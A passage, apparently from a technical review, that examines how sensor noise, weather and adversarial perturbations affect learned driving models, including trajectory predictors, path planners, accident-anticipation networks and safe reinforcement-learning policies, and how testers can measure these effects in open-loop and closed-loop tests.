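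Gibson and colleagues also tested small changes to the map image, using the gradient to choose whether to raise or lower each value. On a scale with a range of 1, changes of 0.01 per value raised the median error by 17.8% in Trajectron++ and 17.3% in AgentFormer. Changes of 0.1 raised it by 162% and 112%, respectively. They suggest that many small effects add up. This hypothesis is plausible, and repeating the measurement with random directions would test it.

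Their study also includes a planner that follows another car at 17.6 m/s and plans an abrupt stop after a perturbation. In one version, the perturbation sets the latest velocity of the car ahead to zero, and stopping is a sensible response to a stationary car. In the other, the perturbation of the map image has a size of 20, compared with 0.01 to 0.1 in the tests of small changes. Neither version is evidence that a small error would stop the car.

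### Selection among candidate paths

Trajectron++ outputs several possible futures with different probabilities. Gibson and colleagues noticed that perturbing the map image often made the model switch from one future to another, whereas perturbing the recorded motion rarely did. Through such a switch, a tiny change in a score can produce a completely different path.

In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in four planners that choose the ego vehicle's path. In all four, a network converts camera images into a map of features seen from above. Learned stages then use this map to score candidate paths, and the planner selects the path with the highest score. DiffusionDrive starts with 20 basic candidates and refines them in two steps. The three GTRS planners use fixed lists of thousands of paths. GTRS-DP scores them with a single stage trained to imitate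 recorded driving, while GTRS-Aug and GTRS-Dense add learned scores for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and progress. None of the planners has a safety filter after the selection.

Suppose the car in the running example is 30 m from the obstacle, and the planner scores the path "brake" at 3.00 and "continue" at 2.90, a decision margin of 0.10. A perturbation that lowers the first score by 0.06 and raises the second by 0.06 changes each by about 2%, but the planner switches from braking at 5 m/s² to not braking at all. The aligned pixel change calculated earlier, 0.157, would be enough to cause this switch even if it affected only one of the scores, while the random change of 0.0002 would be too small.

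More generally, if each score changes by at most L per unit of change in the feature map, a change of size r can reduce the margin m by at most 2Lr. The selection therefore cannot switch if r is smaller than m/(2L). Bouzidi and colleagues treat a change of m/(2L) as large enough to cause a switch. That does not follow, because L is only an upper bound, and the scores may change by less or move in the same direction.

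In a list of 16,384 paths, the best two may be almost identical, so switching between them hardly matters. A more useful measure is the score margin between the selected path and the best-scoring path that involves a different manoeuvre, especially a dangerous one.

Bouzidi and colleagues perturbed the front camera image by at most 8/255 per value, using full access to each model to find harmful changes. They tested the planners on recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, which gives each planned path an overall driving score:

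| Planner | Candidate paths | Collision rate, original images | Collision rate, perturbed images | Fall in driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 20 | 1.0% | 38.4% | 60% |
| GTRS-DP | 4,096 | 11.3% | 50.7% | 80% |
| GTRS-Aug | 8,192 | 9.5% | 45.0% | 73% |
| GTRS-Dense | 16,384 | 7.9% | 25.8% | 40% |

The direction of the perturbation mattered a great deal. When it was instead chosen to change the image-processing network's output as much as possible, DiffusionDrive's collision rate stayed at 1.0% and GTRS-Dense's fell to 5.7%. When simulated patches were pasted onto the images of nearby vehicles, random patterns raised DiffusionDrive's collision rate only from 1.3% to 2.2% and barely affected the other planners, while optimised patterns raised DiffusionDrive's rate to 13.6%. The paper's reported 100% success rate for the pixel perturbations is less informative, because it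 counts every scenario in which the driving score fell at all. By that measure, even the random patches succeeded in 42% to 55% of scenarios.

The collision rates show that the planners are vulnerable, but not that small margins are the cause, since a very sensitive image-processing network could close a large margin too. Bouzidi and colleagues argue that longer candidate lists contain more dangerous paths with scores close to the top score. Yet GTRS-Dense, which has the longest list, was the least affected, while GTRS-Aug, which uses the same kind of safety scores with half as many candidates, did much worse. The experiment also lacks a comparison with a planner that works differently, since all four select from a set of candidates.

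A tester with access to the scores can determine whether selecting between candidates causes a particular model's jumps by gradually increasing the perturbation and recording every candidate's score. If selection is the cause, the path stays almost the same until two scores cross, and then jumps. If the tester repeats the run with the planner forced to keep its original candidate and the path barely changes, the switch produced the jump. In DiffusionDrive, this test also separates the effect of selection from the effect of the refinement steps. A jump from braking to driving into an obstacle is a fault, but a jump can be unavoidable when there are two equally good ways around the obstacle.

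Trying the same perturbed image on another model also helps show whether a sharp response comes from the model or the scene. Perturbations that Bouzidi and colleagues optimised for one planner had almost no effect on planners with a different architecture, so the sharp responses came from the individual models. If several independently trained models all switch at the same point, the scene itself may be sensitive, and the tester should recheck the reference calculation.

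### Hard training labels

A collision label has only two values, so it changes abruptly between neighbouring states. In the running example, the label is "crash" for a true gap of 21.5 m and "no crash" for 22 m. A network that fits such labels closely must change its output sharply between those two gaps.

A network trained on hard labels can still learn a smooth output if the training inputs contain the same noise as the real sensor and the developer trains with squared error or cross-entropy. The best possible output for a given reading is then the average of the labels that occur with it, which is the crash probability. With a sensor error of 0.5 m, this is the smooth curve from the previous section, whose slope never exceeds 0.8 per metre. The output becomes too steep if the developer trains on exact simulator states, or if the network memorises a few examples near the limit distance.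 The output of a network trained on exact states might jump from almost 0 to almost 1 within a few centimetres, a difference that the sensor in the car can't resolve.

*Agile But Safe* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports the problem in a four-legged robot that runs at up to 3.1 m/s. The robot has one policy for running fast and another for recovery. A learned safety value predicts whether the running policy will reach its goal without a collision, and the recovery policy takes over when the value rises above a threshold. The robot also uses the value's gradient to search for a safe motion, so the value's slope matters as well as its sign.

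He, Zhang and colleagues first labelled collisions +1 and everything else −1. The theory behind their method requires a label function with a finite Lipschitz constant, which rules out such a jump, so they replaced the labels of the last ten time steps of each collision with a ramp from −0.8 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. They then mapped the learned value around three obstacles. With the hard labels, the value did not indicate collisions at the sides of the obstacles and had false low points in front of them, where a search for safety could get stuck. The softened labels removed these faults. Hard labels can therefore cause a model to miss hazards as well as respond sharply.

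This comparison is visual and covers only one arrangement of obstacles and a legged robot, so it is only suggestive for cars. Besides affecting smoothness, the softened labels widened the danger zone. The method treats any label above zero as a failure, so the four time steps before a collision now count as failures too. This may explain some of the improvement at the sides of the obstacles.

To test a risk predictor for this cause, an engineer can vary the gap in small steps through the limit distance and compare the steepest slope with the maximum calculated from the sensor noise. The engineer can then retrain the same network with realistic noise in its inputs, or with the fraction of simulated runs that end in a crash as the label, as Wulfe and colleagues did. If the slope falls to the calculated maximum, the training data were the cause. A ramp like the one for the robot suits this comparison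 less well, because its slope depends on the number of time steps the developer chose and not on the probability of a crash.

### Driving up to a safety limit

Some policies are fragile because training rewards them for getting as close as possible to a safety limit. In safe reinforcement learning, the policy earns a reward for making progress and incurs a separate cost for each safety violation. Training maximises the reward while keeping the average cost within a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* that if exceeding the limit would bring more reward, the best policy's expected cost exactly equals the limit.

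For example, suppose the limit is an average of 5 violations per run, a cautious policy averages 1, and a faster policy with a higher reward averages 101. Using the faster policy in a random 4% of runs gives an average of 0.96 × 1 + 0.04 × 101 = 5 violations. This mixture meets the limit and has a higher average reward than the cautious policy, so the cautious policy cannot be the best one. A limit on the average is weak because it allows this mixture, which drives well in 96% of runs and terribly in the rest.

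In the running example, a policy rewarded for speed and penalised only for crashes would brake as late as possible, at a gap of 21.56 m. If the measured gap is half a metre too long, the car hits the obstacle at 2.8 m/s. A policy that starts to brake at 30 m can compensate for the same error by braking at 5.1 instead of 5.0 m/s². A test that compares only the commands can miss this difference, because the outcome depends on how much harder the car can still brake.

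Liu and colleagues tested simulated robots that earn rewards for running fast but must stay below a speed limit and between two boundaries. A car-like robot averaged 0.16 violations per run without perturbations, 16.7 with random noise and 184 with the most harmful perturbations. A four-legged robot averaged 1.3 without perturbations, 2.2 with random noise, 66 with one kind of optimised perturbation and 121 with another. The most harmful perturbations also raised the car-like robot's reward from 561 to 625, as one would expect if it was breaking the speed limit.

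The theorem does not fully explain these results. Without disturbances, most of the trained policies stayed well below the limit of 5 violations per run. A likelier explanation for the car robot is that it ran just below the speed limit, where it caused almost no violations but had little margin for error.

Liu and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the extra cost from perturbing a single time step:

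extra cost ≤ 2LεC(p + γ/(1 − γ))

L is the Lipschitz constant of the policy, ε the size of the perturbation, C the highest possible cost per step, and p the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in the next step. The discount factor γ sets the weight given to later costs. The paper concludes from the term p that a policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. This is good advice, but the bound gives it little support. With the paper's discount factor of 0.995, the second term in the brackets is 199, while p is at most 1. The bound therefore depends almost entirely on the smoothness of the policy and the size of the perturbation.

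The perturbation that changes the command most may not be the most dangerous. For the car robot, it led to 0.04 violations per run, far fewer than random noise, because it mostly slowed the robot down. For a drone, it led to 48 violations, compared with 21 for random noise. Testers therefore have to search directly for perturbations that cause violations.

To find out whether violations occur because the policy leaves too little margin, a tester can first record how close the car comes to the limit distance in unperturbed runs. The tester can then subtract a fixed allowance, such as 1 m, from every measured gap without retraining the policy. The policy then brakes earlier but responds to changes in the gap as before. If most of the violations under perturbation disappear, the policy was driving too close to the limit.

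### Tuning for one level of sensor noise

A system can also be fragile because its developers tuned it to be as accurate as possible in the conditions of its training data. Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019), in *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, prove this for a simple class of estimators, which combine a prediction with a new measurement:

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction)

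The gain K determines how strongly the estimate follows the measurement. A Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking moving objects, uses the gain that gives the smallest average error for the expected noise. For a single update of the gap, with variance q for the prediction and r for the measurement, the variance of the new estimate is

(1 − K)²q + K²r

Suppose that the prediction has a standard deviation of 1 m and the sensor has one of 0.5 m in clear weather. The best gain is then 0.8, which gives a typical error of 0.45 m, while a gain of 0.5 gives 0.56 m. If rain triples the sensor error to 1.5 m and the system doesn't adjust, the typical error rises to 1.22 m with a gain of 0.8 but only to 0.90 m with a gain of 0.5. The higher gain is now less accurate because each unit of additional measurement variance adds K² to the error variance, which is 0.64 for a gain of 0.8 and 0.25 for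 a gain of 0.5.

Al Makdah and colleagues prove that the same trade-off holds when the estimator tracks a system over time. The lowest achievable sensitivity to noise falls steadily as the allowed error in normal conditions grows. The range runs from the Kalman filter to a gain of zero, where the estimate doesn't depend on the sensor at all and so can't react to a hazard. They also compared six estimators on a simulated vehicle-tracking task, using camera position errors from the driving simulator CARLA in clear and rainy weather. The most accurate estimator in clear weather had the largest relative loss of accuracy in rain.

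Sensitivity in this proof means how much a higher noise level changes the average error, not the response to one worst-case input. The proof covers linear estimators with a fixed gain, so it does not show that every accurate neural network must be fragile. It also assumes that the system does not detect the change in noise. If the car in the example detected the rain and lowered its gain to 0.31, its typical error would be 0.83 m, lower than with either fixed gain.

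A tester can measure the effective gain of a learned estimator by shifting one reading slightly and checking how much of the shift appears in the estimate. If the gain is close to the best value for the training noise but too high for the noise on the road, the estimator learned correctly from training conditions that don't match the road.

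## Measuring how risk scores and planned paths respond

The checks described so far explain a sharp response in one scene. To learn how common and how large such responses are, testers run the model on many recorded scenes, noting its output in each for the recorded observation x and then for a changed observation x′. This open-loop test takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but its result depends heavily on which changes the tester allows.

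### Choosing and sizing the perturbations

The limits of the perturbation set should come from the errors of the vehicle's own sensors and tracking software. An engineer can measure these errors by driving with a more precise reference instrument and comparing the readings. Suppose that in the running example the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the speed. If they are Gaussian, a limit of three standard deviations, or 1.5 m, includes 99.7% of the gap errors. Real errors can be more extreme, for instance when the tracker jumps to a neighbouring object, so taking the limit from the measured errors is safer than assuming they are Gaussian.

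Separate limits for gap and speed allow both errors to reach their maximum at once, which hardly ever happens if they are independent. A combined limit avoids this:

(δ_d/σ_d)² + (δ_v/σ_v)² ≤ 9.2

Here δ_d and δ_v are the errors in gap and speed, and σ_d and σ_v are their standard deviations. For independent Gaussian errors, 99% of combinations satisfy this condition. It allows a gap error of up to 1.5 m when the speed error is zero, but only 1.1 m when the speed error is 1.1 m/s.

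In *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, Yu, Han and colleagues base their perturbation limits on a detector's measured output. They study an attack in which small cardboard discs near a parked car disturb the lidar readings of a passing automated vehicle. They simulated 1,000 random arrangements of discs and recorded how far the detector's estimates of the parked car's position and heading moved. They then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each quantity and limited the perturbations to three standard deviations. These limits apply to the effect of discs on this detector, and the same procedure on undisturbed recordings would give limits for ordinary errors. Gibson and colleagues did not base the 40 m perturbations they applied to recorded positions on sensor measurements.

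The tester also has to decide how errors in successive frames relate to each other. Suppose a model calculates closing speed from two gap readings taken 0.1 seconds apart. Independent errors of 0.5 m in the readings produce a typical speed error of √2 × 0.5/0.1, or 7 m/s, while a constant offset of 0.5 m produces none. For a model that averages ten gap readings, the constant offset is worse, because averaging shrinks only the independent errors, to about 0.16 m. Testers therefore need to measure how long real errors persist and imitate that. A simple recipe combines each error with fresh noise to produce the next:

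e_t = ρe_{t−1} + √(1 − ρ²) σw_t

Here w_t is a new random number from a standard Gaussian distribution, and ρ sets how long errors last. The standard deviation of the error stays at σ. With ρ = 0.9 and ten frames per second, an error fades over about a second.

Most tests digitally alter recorded images or point clouds, which lets the tester apply the same change to thousands of scenes. A real object, such as a printed pattern, also has to work from changing distances and angles and in different light, so a harmful digital change does not prove that anyone could produce the same effect on a road.

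A full test stays within the chosen limits and includes random draws from the measured errors, natural changes such as fog, and an optimised search for the worst case. The search is needed because random changes alone can miss the worst case, as Bouzidi and colleagues' random patches did.

The average output change can hide the cases that matter. If a policy wrongly reduces its braking by 5 m/s² in one of 100 scenes and doesn't change it in the rest, the average change is only 0.05 m/s². A useful report also gives the median, the 95th and 99th percentiles, the largest change, and the share of scenes in which the output crosses a threshold, such as the alert level. For a model that uses random numbers, the report should include the difference between repeated runs on the same unperturbed input, because the test can't distinguish effects smaller than this difference from chance.

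### Perturbations that change the right answer

The most common mistake in these tests is to count every change in output as a fault. In the running example, with a sensor error of 0.5 m, the correct crash risk rises from 19% to 55% if the measured gap shrinks from 22 m to 21.5 m, so a predictor that stays at 19% is wrong. At 40 m, the same 0.5 m change leaves the correct risk at practically zero, so any visible response is a fault.

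The tester can allow for this by calculating a reference value r for both observations and subtracting its change from the model's change:

excess response = [f(x′) − f(x)] − [r(x′) − r(x)]

In the example, the reference rises by 0.36. A predictor that goes from 0.20 to 0.90 has an excess response of +0.34, which indicates brittleness. One that stays at 0.20 has an excess response of −0.36, which indicates a missing reaction. The reference has to be based on the same kind of input the model receives. If the model gets exact simulator values instead of noisy measurements, the correct risk jumps from 0 to 1 between the same two gaps.

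No formula gives the reference answer for a camera image. Testers can use only changes that should not affect the right answer, and ask people to check a sample of the altered images. Fog, darkness and heavy blur are harder to judge, because slowing down may be the right response. It therefore helps to report the direction of each change in output. A policy that brakes earlier in fog and one that stops braking for the car ahead may deviate equally far from their original paths, but only the second has become more dangerous.

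### Accident scores

CRASH is an accident-anticipation model for dashcam video. It detects road users, converts them and the whole frame into lists of numbers called features, combines these over time, and gives each frame an accident score. Wang, Wang and Lai (2026), in *SECURE*, report that small perturbations make these scores unstable. They define four conditions for a robust version of the model, which they also call SECURE:

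| | Close to the original CRASH | Stable under perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Accident score f | D(f(x), f\*(x)) ≤ γ₁ | D(f(x), f(x + δ)) ≤ γ₂ |
| Internal features h | D(h(x), h\*(x)) ≤ β₁ | D(h(x), h(x + δ)) ≤ β₂ |

D is the mean squared difference, the asterisk marks the original CRASH, and the stability conditions apply to every perturbation δ no larger than ε. None of the four conditions depends on whether an accident happens. A model that gives every video a score of 0.3 would meet both stability conditions perfectly. The closeness conditions rule out such a model only by requiring the new model to be close to CRASH, whose instability was the original problem.

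The fine-tuning starts from CRASH and keeps its original training loss, which uses real outcomes by rewarding high scores before accidents and low scores in safe videos. It adds one penalty for each condition, with a weight of 50 for the two score penalties and 0.01 for the two feature penalties. Each training step runs a 20-step gradient search for the perturbation within ε = 0.01 that makes the penalties largest.

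The tests add Gaussian noise to the features of each frame or to the weights of a network layer that combines frames over time. Wang and colleagues describe the feature noise as a stand-in for sensor noise, but real camera noise would affect the pixels and then pass through the feature extractor, and they do not measure how it would change the features. We therefore can't tell whether a feature noise of 0.2 corresponds to a grainy image or to one that no camera would produce. Noise in the weights does not correspond to any sensor error.

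The results use average precision, the area under the curve of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) against recall (the share of accidents found). The two test datasets are the Dashcam Accident Dataset (DAD) and the Car Crash Dataset (CCD).

| Test | CRASH, DAD | SECURE, DAD | CRASH, CCD | SECURE, CCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 67.2% | 68.7% | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| Feature noise, 0.2 | 63.4% | 68.3% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
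| Weight noise, 0.2 | 44.7% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 81.5% |

Feature noise modestly lowers CRASH's precision, by 3.8 points on one dataset and 0.4 on the other. It also shortens CRASH's average warning time on CCD from 4.55 to 3.97 seconds, while SECURE's falls from 4.58 to 4.48. Noise in the weights causes the largest losses. SECURE does better in each of these comparisons, but the study does not fully separate the effects of its penalties and extra training. In the comparison of individual penalties, the version with none of them exactly matches the original CRASH's results, so it apparently received no further training.

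Average precision is also a poor measure of sensitivity, because it depends only on how the scores rank. If noise raised every score from below the alert threshold to above it without changing their order, average precision would stay the same, but the system would raise a constant alarm. Warning time can increase even as predictions get worse, because false early alarms lengthen it. Under weight noise, CRASH's average warning time on DAD rose from 3.02 to 3.12 seconds while its precision fell to 44.7%, not far above the 35% that random scores would achieve. Measuring the change in each video's score and the share of videos that cross the alert threshold would avoid both problems.

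Liu, Guan and colleagues (2025) report steadier scores in *ROAR*. They split each frame's features into averages and differences of neighbouring values, so that their model can treat broad patterns and fine detail separately. In tests with Gaussian noise on a third dataset, A3D, average precision fell only from 95.3% to 94.6% at a variance of 0.1 and to 92.3% at a variance of 20.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because 1,087 of the collection's 1,201 clips show accidents. If the test clips have the same mix, random scores would reach about 90.5%, and the noise would cut the model's lead over chance by more than half, from 4.8 points to 1.8. The paper also describes the noise as a way of training the model, and does not make clear whether it acts on pixels or features. The comparison models ran only on clean data, so the test does not show that ROAR is more robust than they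 are.

In *Domain-Enhanced Dual-Branch Model for Efficient and Interpretable Accident Anticipation*, Guan, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested a model that compares dashcam images with the text of accident reports. They altered the video itself by adding pixel noise with a standard deviation of 25, halving the resolution, covering the right half of the picture, or repeatedly removing ten frames (half a second). The accident score hardly changed at lower resolution and stayed fairly stable under noise. But the model predicted an accident more readily when half the picture was covered or frames were missing, and its score rose and fell in time with the missing frames.

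Guan and colleagues suggest that the model associates missing images with crashes because dashcams sometimes lose their picture during a crash. This is a plausible case of brittleness, since losing sight of the road justifies caution but is not evidence that vehicles are about to collide. The experiment used a single video, which contained an accident, so a falsely raised score looked like a correct warning. Removing frames from accident-free videos would show how many false alarms the effect causes.

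These results are compatible with the instability reported for CRASH. The three studies perturbed different things, by amounts that have no common scale, and none reported how much the scores of individual videos changed across a whole test set.

### Forecasts of other vehicles' paths

A trajectory predictor receives the past positions of other road users. In data recorded at ten frames per second, moving one of these positions by 0.5 m implies that the vehicle sped up by 5 m/s and slowed down again within two frames, an acceleration of about 100 m/s². This change is acceptable as a simulated measurement error if the tracker makes such errors, but it is useless for testing how the predictor handles unusual driving, because no car can move that way.

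Researchers have developed two main ways of keeping the altered path drivable, which Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) summarise. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, shrank each perturbation until speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stayed within limits based on recorded traffic. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *AdvDO*, instead perturbed the acceleration a and the curvature κ of the path. A simple vehicle model then recalculates the speed v and heading θ after each time step Δt:

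v_new = v + aΔt
θ_new = θ + vκΔt

The car then moves a distance of v_newΔt in its new direction. If a and κ stay within the limits of a real car, the whole path does too.

A small change to a car's observed path can change the correct forecast, even if the new path is drivable. If a car accelerates by an extra 0.5 m/s² for the last two seconds before the forecast, it ends up 1 m further along and 1 m/s faster. Four seconds later it should be 5 m further along, even if the extra acceleration stops when the forecast begins. A tester who compares the new forecast with the originally recorded future would count this correct shift as a 5 m error.

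Schumann and colleagues give the example of a car that is about to turn left. A change to its past path may leave it moving too fast or badly placed to make the turn. If the predictor then forecasts that the car will go straight, the forecast is right, although the recording still shows a left turn. Their method perturbs the past and future paths together and limits the changes to both, so that the car can drive the whole path and still makes its original manoeuvre. They also search for paths on which the car collides with the ego vehicle while the predictor forecasts a safe pass.

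Adversarial tests on a recent predictor produced larger forecast errors and more collisions, but some of these errors may be unavoidable. If two futures are possible from the same past, an attacker who also chooses the future can always pick the one the predictor considered less likely. To attribute an error to the model, the tester has to show that the past path contained evidence of the coming collision.

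The attack with cardboard discs avoids this difficulty because the car stays parked, so the correct forecast stays the same. Yu and colleagues selected 50 recorded scenes by hand and simulated three discs of 0.1 m radius. An earlier method optimised the disturbance for only the latest frame, while theirs disturbs five successive frames.

| Placement of the discs | Scenes with a predicted collision | Average shift of the ego vehicle's plan |
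|---|---|---|
| No discs | 0% | 0 m |
| Best of many random placements | 27% | 1.00 m |
| Optimised for one frame | 42% | 1.19 m |
| Optimised for five frames | 64% | 2.39 m |

The search clearly matters, since even the best random placements caused fewer than half as many predicted collisions as the five-frame method. The exact percentages are less certain, because the five-frame result varied from 44% to 68% when only the number of candidate solutions in the search changed.

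The disturbance also has to last as the vehicle approaches. Over the last four time steps, the five-frame method caused predicted collisions in 53% of cases on average, compared with 26% for the one-frame method. The five-frame method still worked when the ego vehicle passed up to a metre from the expected position, whereas an offset of 10 cm made the one-frame method ineffective. When Yu and colleagues applied the same disc positions to a different predictor, AgentFormer, the two methods caused predicted collisions in 26% and 28% of scenes, compared with 14% for random placements. Much of the five-frame method's advantage over the one-frame method therefore depended on the predictor.

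### Planned paths

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *Lost in Fog*, provide one of the more detailed sets of measurements for planners that use camera images. They ran Alpamayo-R1, the model that writes a short explanation before planning 64 waypoints, on 1,996 recorded scenes. Each scene had eight altered versions, each with the same change applied to all cameras. On the unaltered scenes, the planned path was on average 2.00 m from the path that the human driver took.

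| Perturbation | Average distance from the human path | Explanation changed | Path moved by more than 5 m in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise, 10 | 2.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Light fog | 2.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Brightness × 1.6 | 2.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Brightness × 0.4 | 2.06 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Pixel noise, 30 | 2.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Heavy fog | 2.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |
| Pixel noise, 50 | 2.16 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
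| Pixel noise, 70 | 2.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |

The average distance from the human path hardly reflects the model's response. At the lower brightness, this distance rose by about 5 cm, although more than half of the planned paths moved by over 5 m in total. A planned path can shift towards the human path, or from one side of it to the other, without increasing the distance. To measure sensitivity, the tester has to compare the paths planned with and without the perturbation.

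The main finding is that the path moved by 21.8 m on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 m when it did not. Each figure is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts of all 64 waypoints. Dividing by √64 gives a typical shift per waypoint of 2.7 m when the explanation changed and 0.5 m when it did not. The 21.8 m cannot be an average shift per waypoint, because the average error would then have risen far above 2.3 m.

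On the same scale, the 5 m threshold equals about 0.6 m per waypoint. If the shift grows steadily along the path, it reaches 1.1 m at the last waypoint. Priyadershi and Frtunikj write that exceeding this threshold is enough to carry the car across several lanes at motorway speed, but exceeding it does not show that the car would move that far sideways. Some of the shift may also lie along the road, which would change the car's speed but not its lane.

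They acknowledge that the link between explanations and paths is a correlation. Part of it may also have a technical cause. They reset the random seed before every run, but Alpamayo uses random numbers both to choose the words of its explanation and to start its path. If both draw on the same sequence, changing the explanation's length changes the path's starting point. Running the unaltered images with several seeds would show how much of the 21.8 m comes from this.

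The changed explanations give clearer evidence of faults. In one example, the original explanation is that the car should keep its distance because a vehicle is directly ahead. With noise, the explanation is that nothing needs attention, although the vehicle is still there, and the model continues in its lane. The average error also increased most in scenes with stop signals (by up to 0.36 m) and in scenes where the car follows another vehicle (by up to 0.34 m).

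Priyadershi and Frtunikj fit a straight line to the four noise levels, which gives about 5 cm of extra error for every 10 units of noise. The measured increases are 6, 9 and 14 cm for successive steps of 20 units, so the error grows faster at higher noise, and extending the line beyond a noise level of 70 would probably underestimate the error. The noise was independent in each frame, so it is a weak test for lasting faults such as a dirty lens.

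To compare models, testers need to give them all the same altered images. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) do this in *GWMDriveVLA* for several vision-language-action models on 12,146 recorded scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark. Their five main corruptions are blur, halved brightness, motion blur, strong image compression and pixel noise, and they test weather effects separately. NAVSIM scores each four-second plan from 0 to 100.

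| Model | Original images | Average of five corruptions | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 83.9 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 86.1 |
| NoRD, before reinforcement learning | 76.6 | 75.9 | 71.9 | 73.2 |

The first four models score within 1.5 points of each other on the original images, but AutoVLA loses more than 30 points in fog and snow, while Qwen-Drive loses less than 2. Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models, and snow reversed the order of 17 of the 55 possible pairs. A good score on clear images is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well in bad weather.

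NoRD's score falls the least under the five main corruptions, but it is also by far the lowest. Fu and colleagues point out that a model can appear robust because it ignores the camera. They check this by replacing every image with plain grey and measuring how much the score falls. If it barely falls, the model did well on the corruption test because it makes little use of the images. An experiment by He and colleagues without camera images revealed the same problem.

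If a planner has been trained on some corruptions, the test set should also include corruptions of different kinds. Fu and colleagues trained one planner on blurred and darkened images as well as clear ones, which cut its average loss on those two corruptions from 2.20 points to 0.38. The improvement was smaller on corruptions left out of training, and almost all of it came from motion blur, which resembles ordinary blur.

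A small change in a planned path can cause a large change in its NAVSIM score, because the score multiplies terms for avoiding collisions and staying on the drivable area by a weighted average of progress, time to collision and comfort. A plan that slightly crosses the edge of the road can therefore drop from a high score to zero. Fu and colleagues used one planner to generate six plans for each scene from identical images but different random numbers. In 153 scenes, the scores of the best and worst plans differed by at least 50 points, and in 143 of these the two plans stayed within a metre of each other throughout.

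Some of these jumps reflect physical sensitivity. Because of the jumps, a large fall in the score does not prove that the planner responded sharply, so testers should report the shift of the path alongside the change in score. The random numbers have little effect on the score averaged over all scenes. For the five models tested this way, the overall score varied by at most 0.18 points across six runs, so the losses of several points under corruption are not due to chance.

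### Effects that open-loop tests miss

An open-loop test evaluates a whole plan, but a car usually drives only the beginning of each plan before the next one replaces it. A large deviation five seconds ahead may never happen if the next plan corrects it, whereas a small deviation at the start of every plan can carry the car into a position that none of the recordings contain. Other road users also keep to their recorded paths in these tests, so they do not make room for the car or react when it brakes for no reason. The path shifts in *Lost in Fog* and the NAVSIM scores therefore cannot be converted into crash rates.

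How long an error lasts can matter more than its size. In the running example, a car 30 m from the obstacle needs to brake at 5 m/s². If a perturbation makes the policy output no braking for one frame of 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 1.5 m and then needs 5.4 m/s², well within its braking limit. If the error lasts for six frames, the gap shrinks to 21 m, and the car can no longer stop in time. An open-loop test of single frames records the same change of 5 m/s² in both cases.

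## Testing whether the car still drives safely in simulation

Closed-loop simulation lets testers count collisions directly and observe whether the policy recovers from an error.

### How errors shrink or build up

If the obstacle in the running example first becomes visible at 30 m, the car has 8.44 m to spare before it reaches the limit distance. At ten frames a second, every frame in which the policy misses the obstacle uses up 1.5 m of this:

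| Frames missed in a row | Gap when the policy first brakes | Required braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 m | 5.0 m/s² | Stops |
| 3 | 25.5 m | 6.3 m/s² | Stops |
| 5 | 22.5 m | 7.5 m/s² | Stops |
| 6 | 21 m | 8.3 m/s² | Hits at 3 m/s |
| 10 | 15 m | 15 m/s² | Hits at 10 m/s |

The allowance of five missed frames falls at higher speeds, to two at 17 m/s and zero at 18 m/s.

Scattered misses can be worse than a single block of consecutive misses. If the policy misses every second frame throughout the approach and releases the brakes each time, the average braking cannot exceed 4 m/s². The car then needs 35.6 m to stop and hits the obstacle at 6.7 m/s. A tracking program that retains the obstacle for a few frames after each detection would prevent this collision. It would not help with six frames missed at the start, because the obstacle would not have been detected yet.

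Steering errors can shrink or grow. A simple model of the car's sideways distance e from the lane centre is

e_new = ρe + δ

where δ is the distance that the perturbation adds in each frame and ρ is the share of the existing offset that remains after the policy's correction. Suppose δ is 2 cm. If ρ is 0.9, the offset levels off at δ/(1 − ρ), or 20 cm. If ρ is 1, the policy doesn't correct the offset at all, and it reaches 2 m after ten seconds. If ρ is 1.02, so that the policy slightly amplifies the offset, it reaches 6.2 m. An open-loop test on recorded images measures the 2 cm, which is the same in all three cases, and gives no information about ρ.

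How well a policy corrects can also depend on how far the car is from the lane centre. Human drivers rarely stray far from the centre, so recordings contain few examples of how to return to it. Suppose a policy corrects with ρ = 0.9 up to 50 cm from the centre but not beyond. A perturbation of 2 cm per frame then leads to an offset that levels off at 20 cm, and 4 cm per frame leads to one that levels off at 40 cm. At 6 cm per frame, the offset would level off at 60 cm, but the policy stops correcting at 50 cm, so the car keeps drifting. Someone who tested only the two smaller perturbations would see a steady offset proportional to the perturbation, with no sign of this drift.

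Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BridgeSim*, study policies that score well in open-loop tests but fail in closed loop. AD-MLP, a simple network, is an extreme case. *Software-Hardware Co-optimization for Modular E2E AV Paradigm* (2026) explains that it can do well on the nuScenes recordings because about 75% of the scenes involve driving straight ahead. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) lists closed-loop results from *Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that runs in the CARLA driving simulator. AD-MLP failed on every route, while the best model in the comparison succeeded on 72%.

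### Delayed commands

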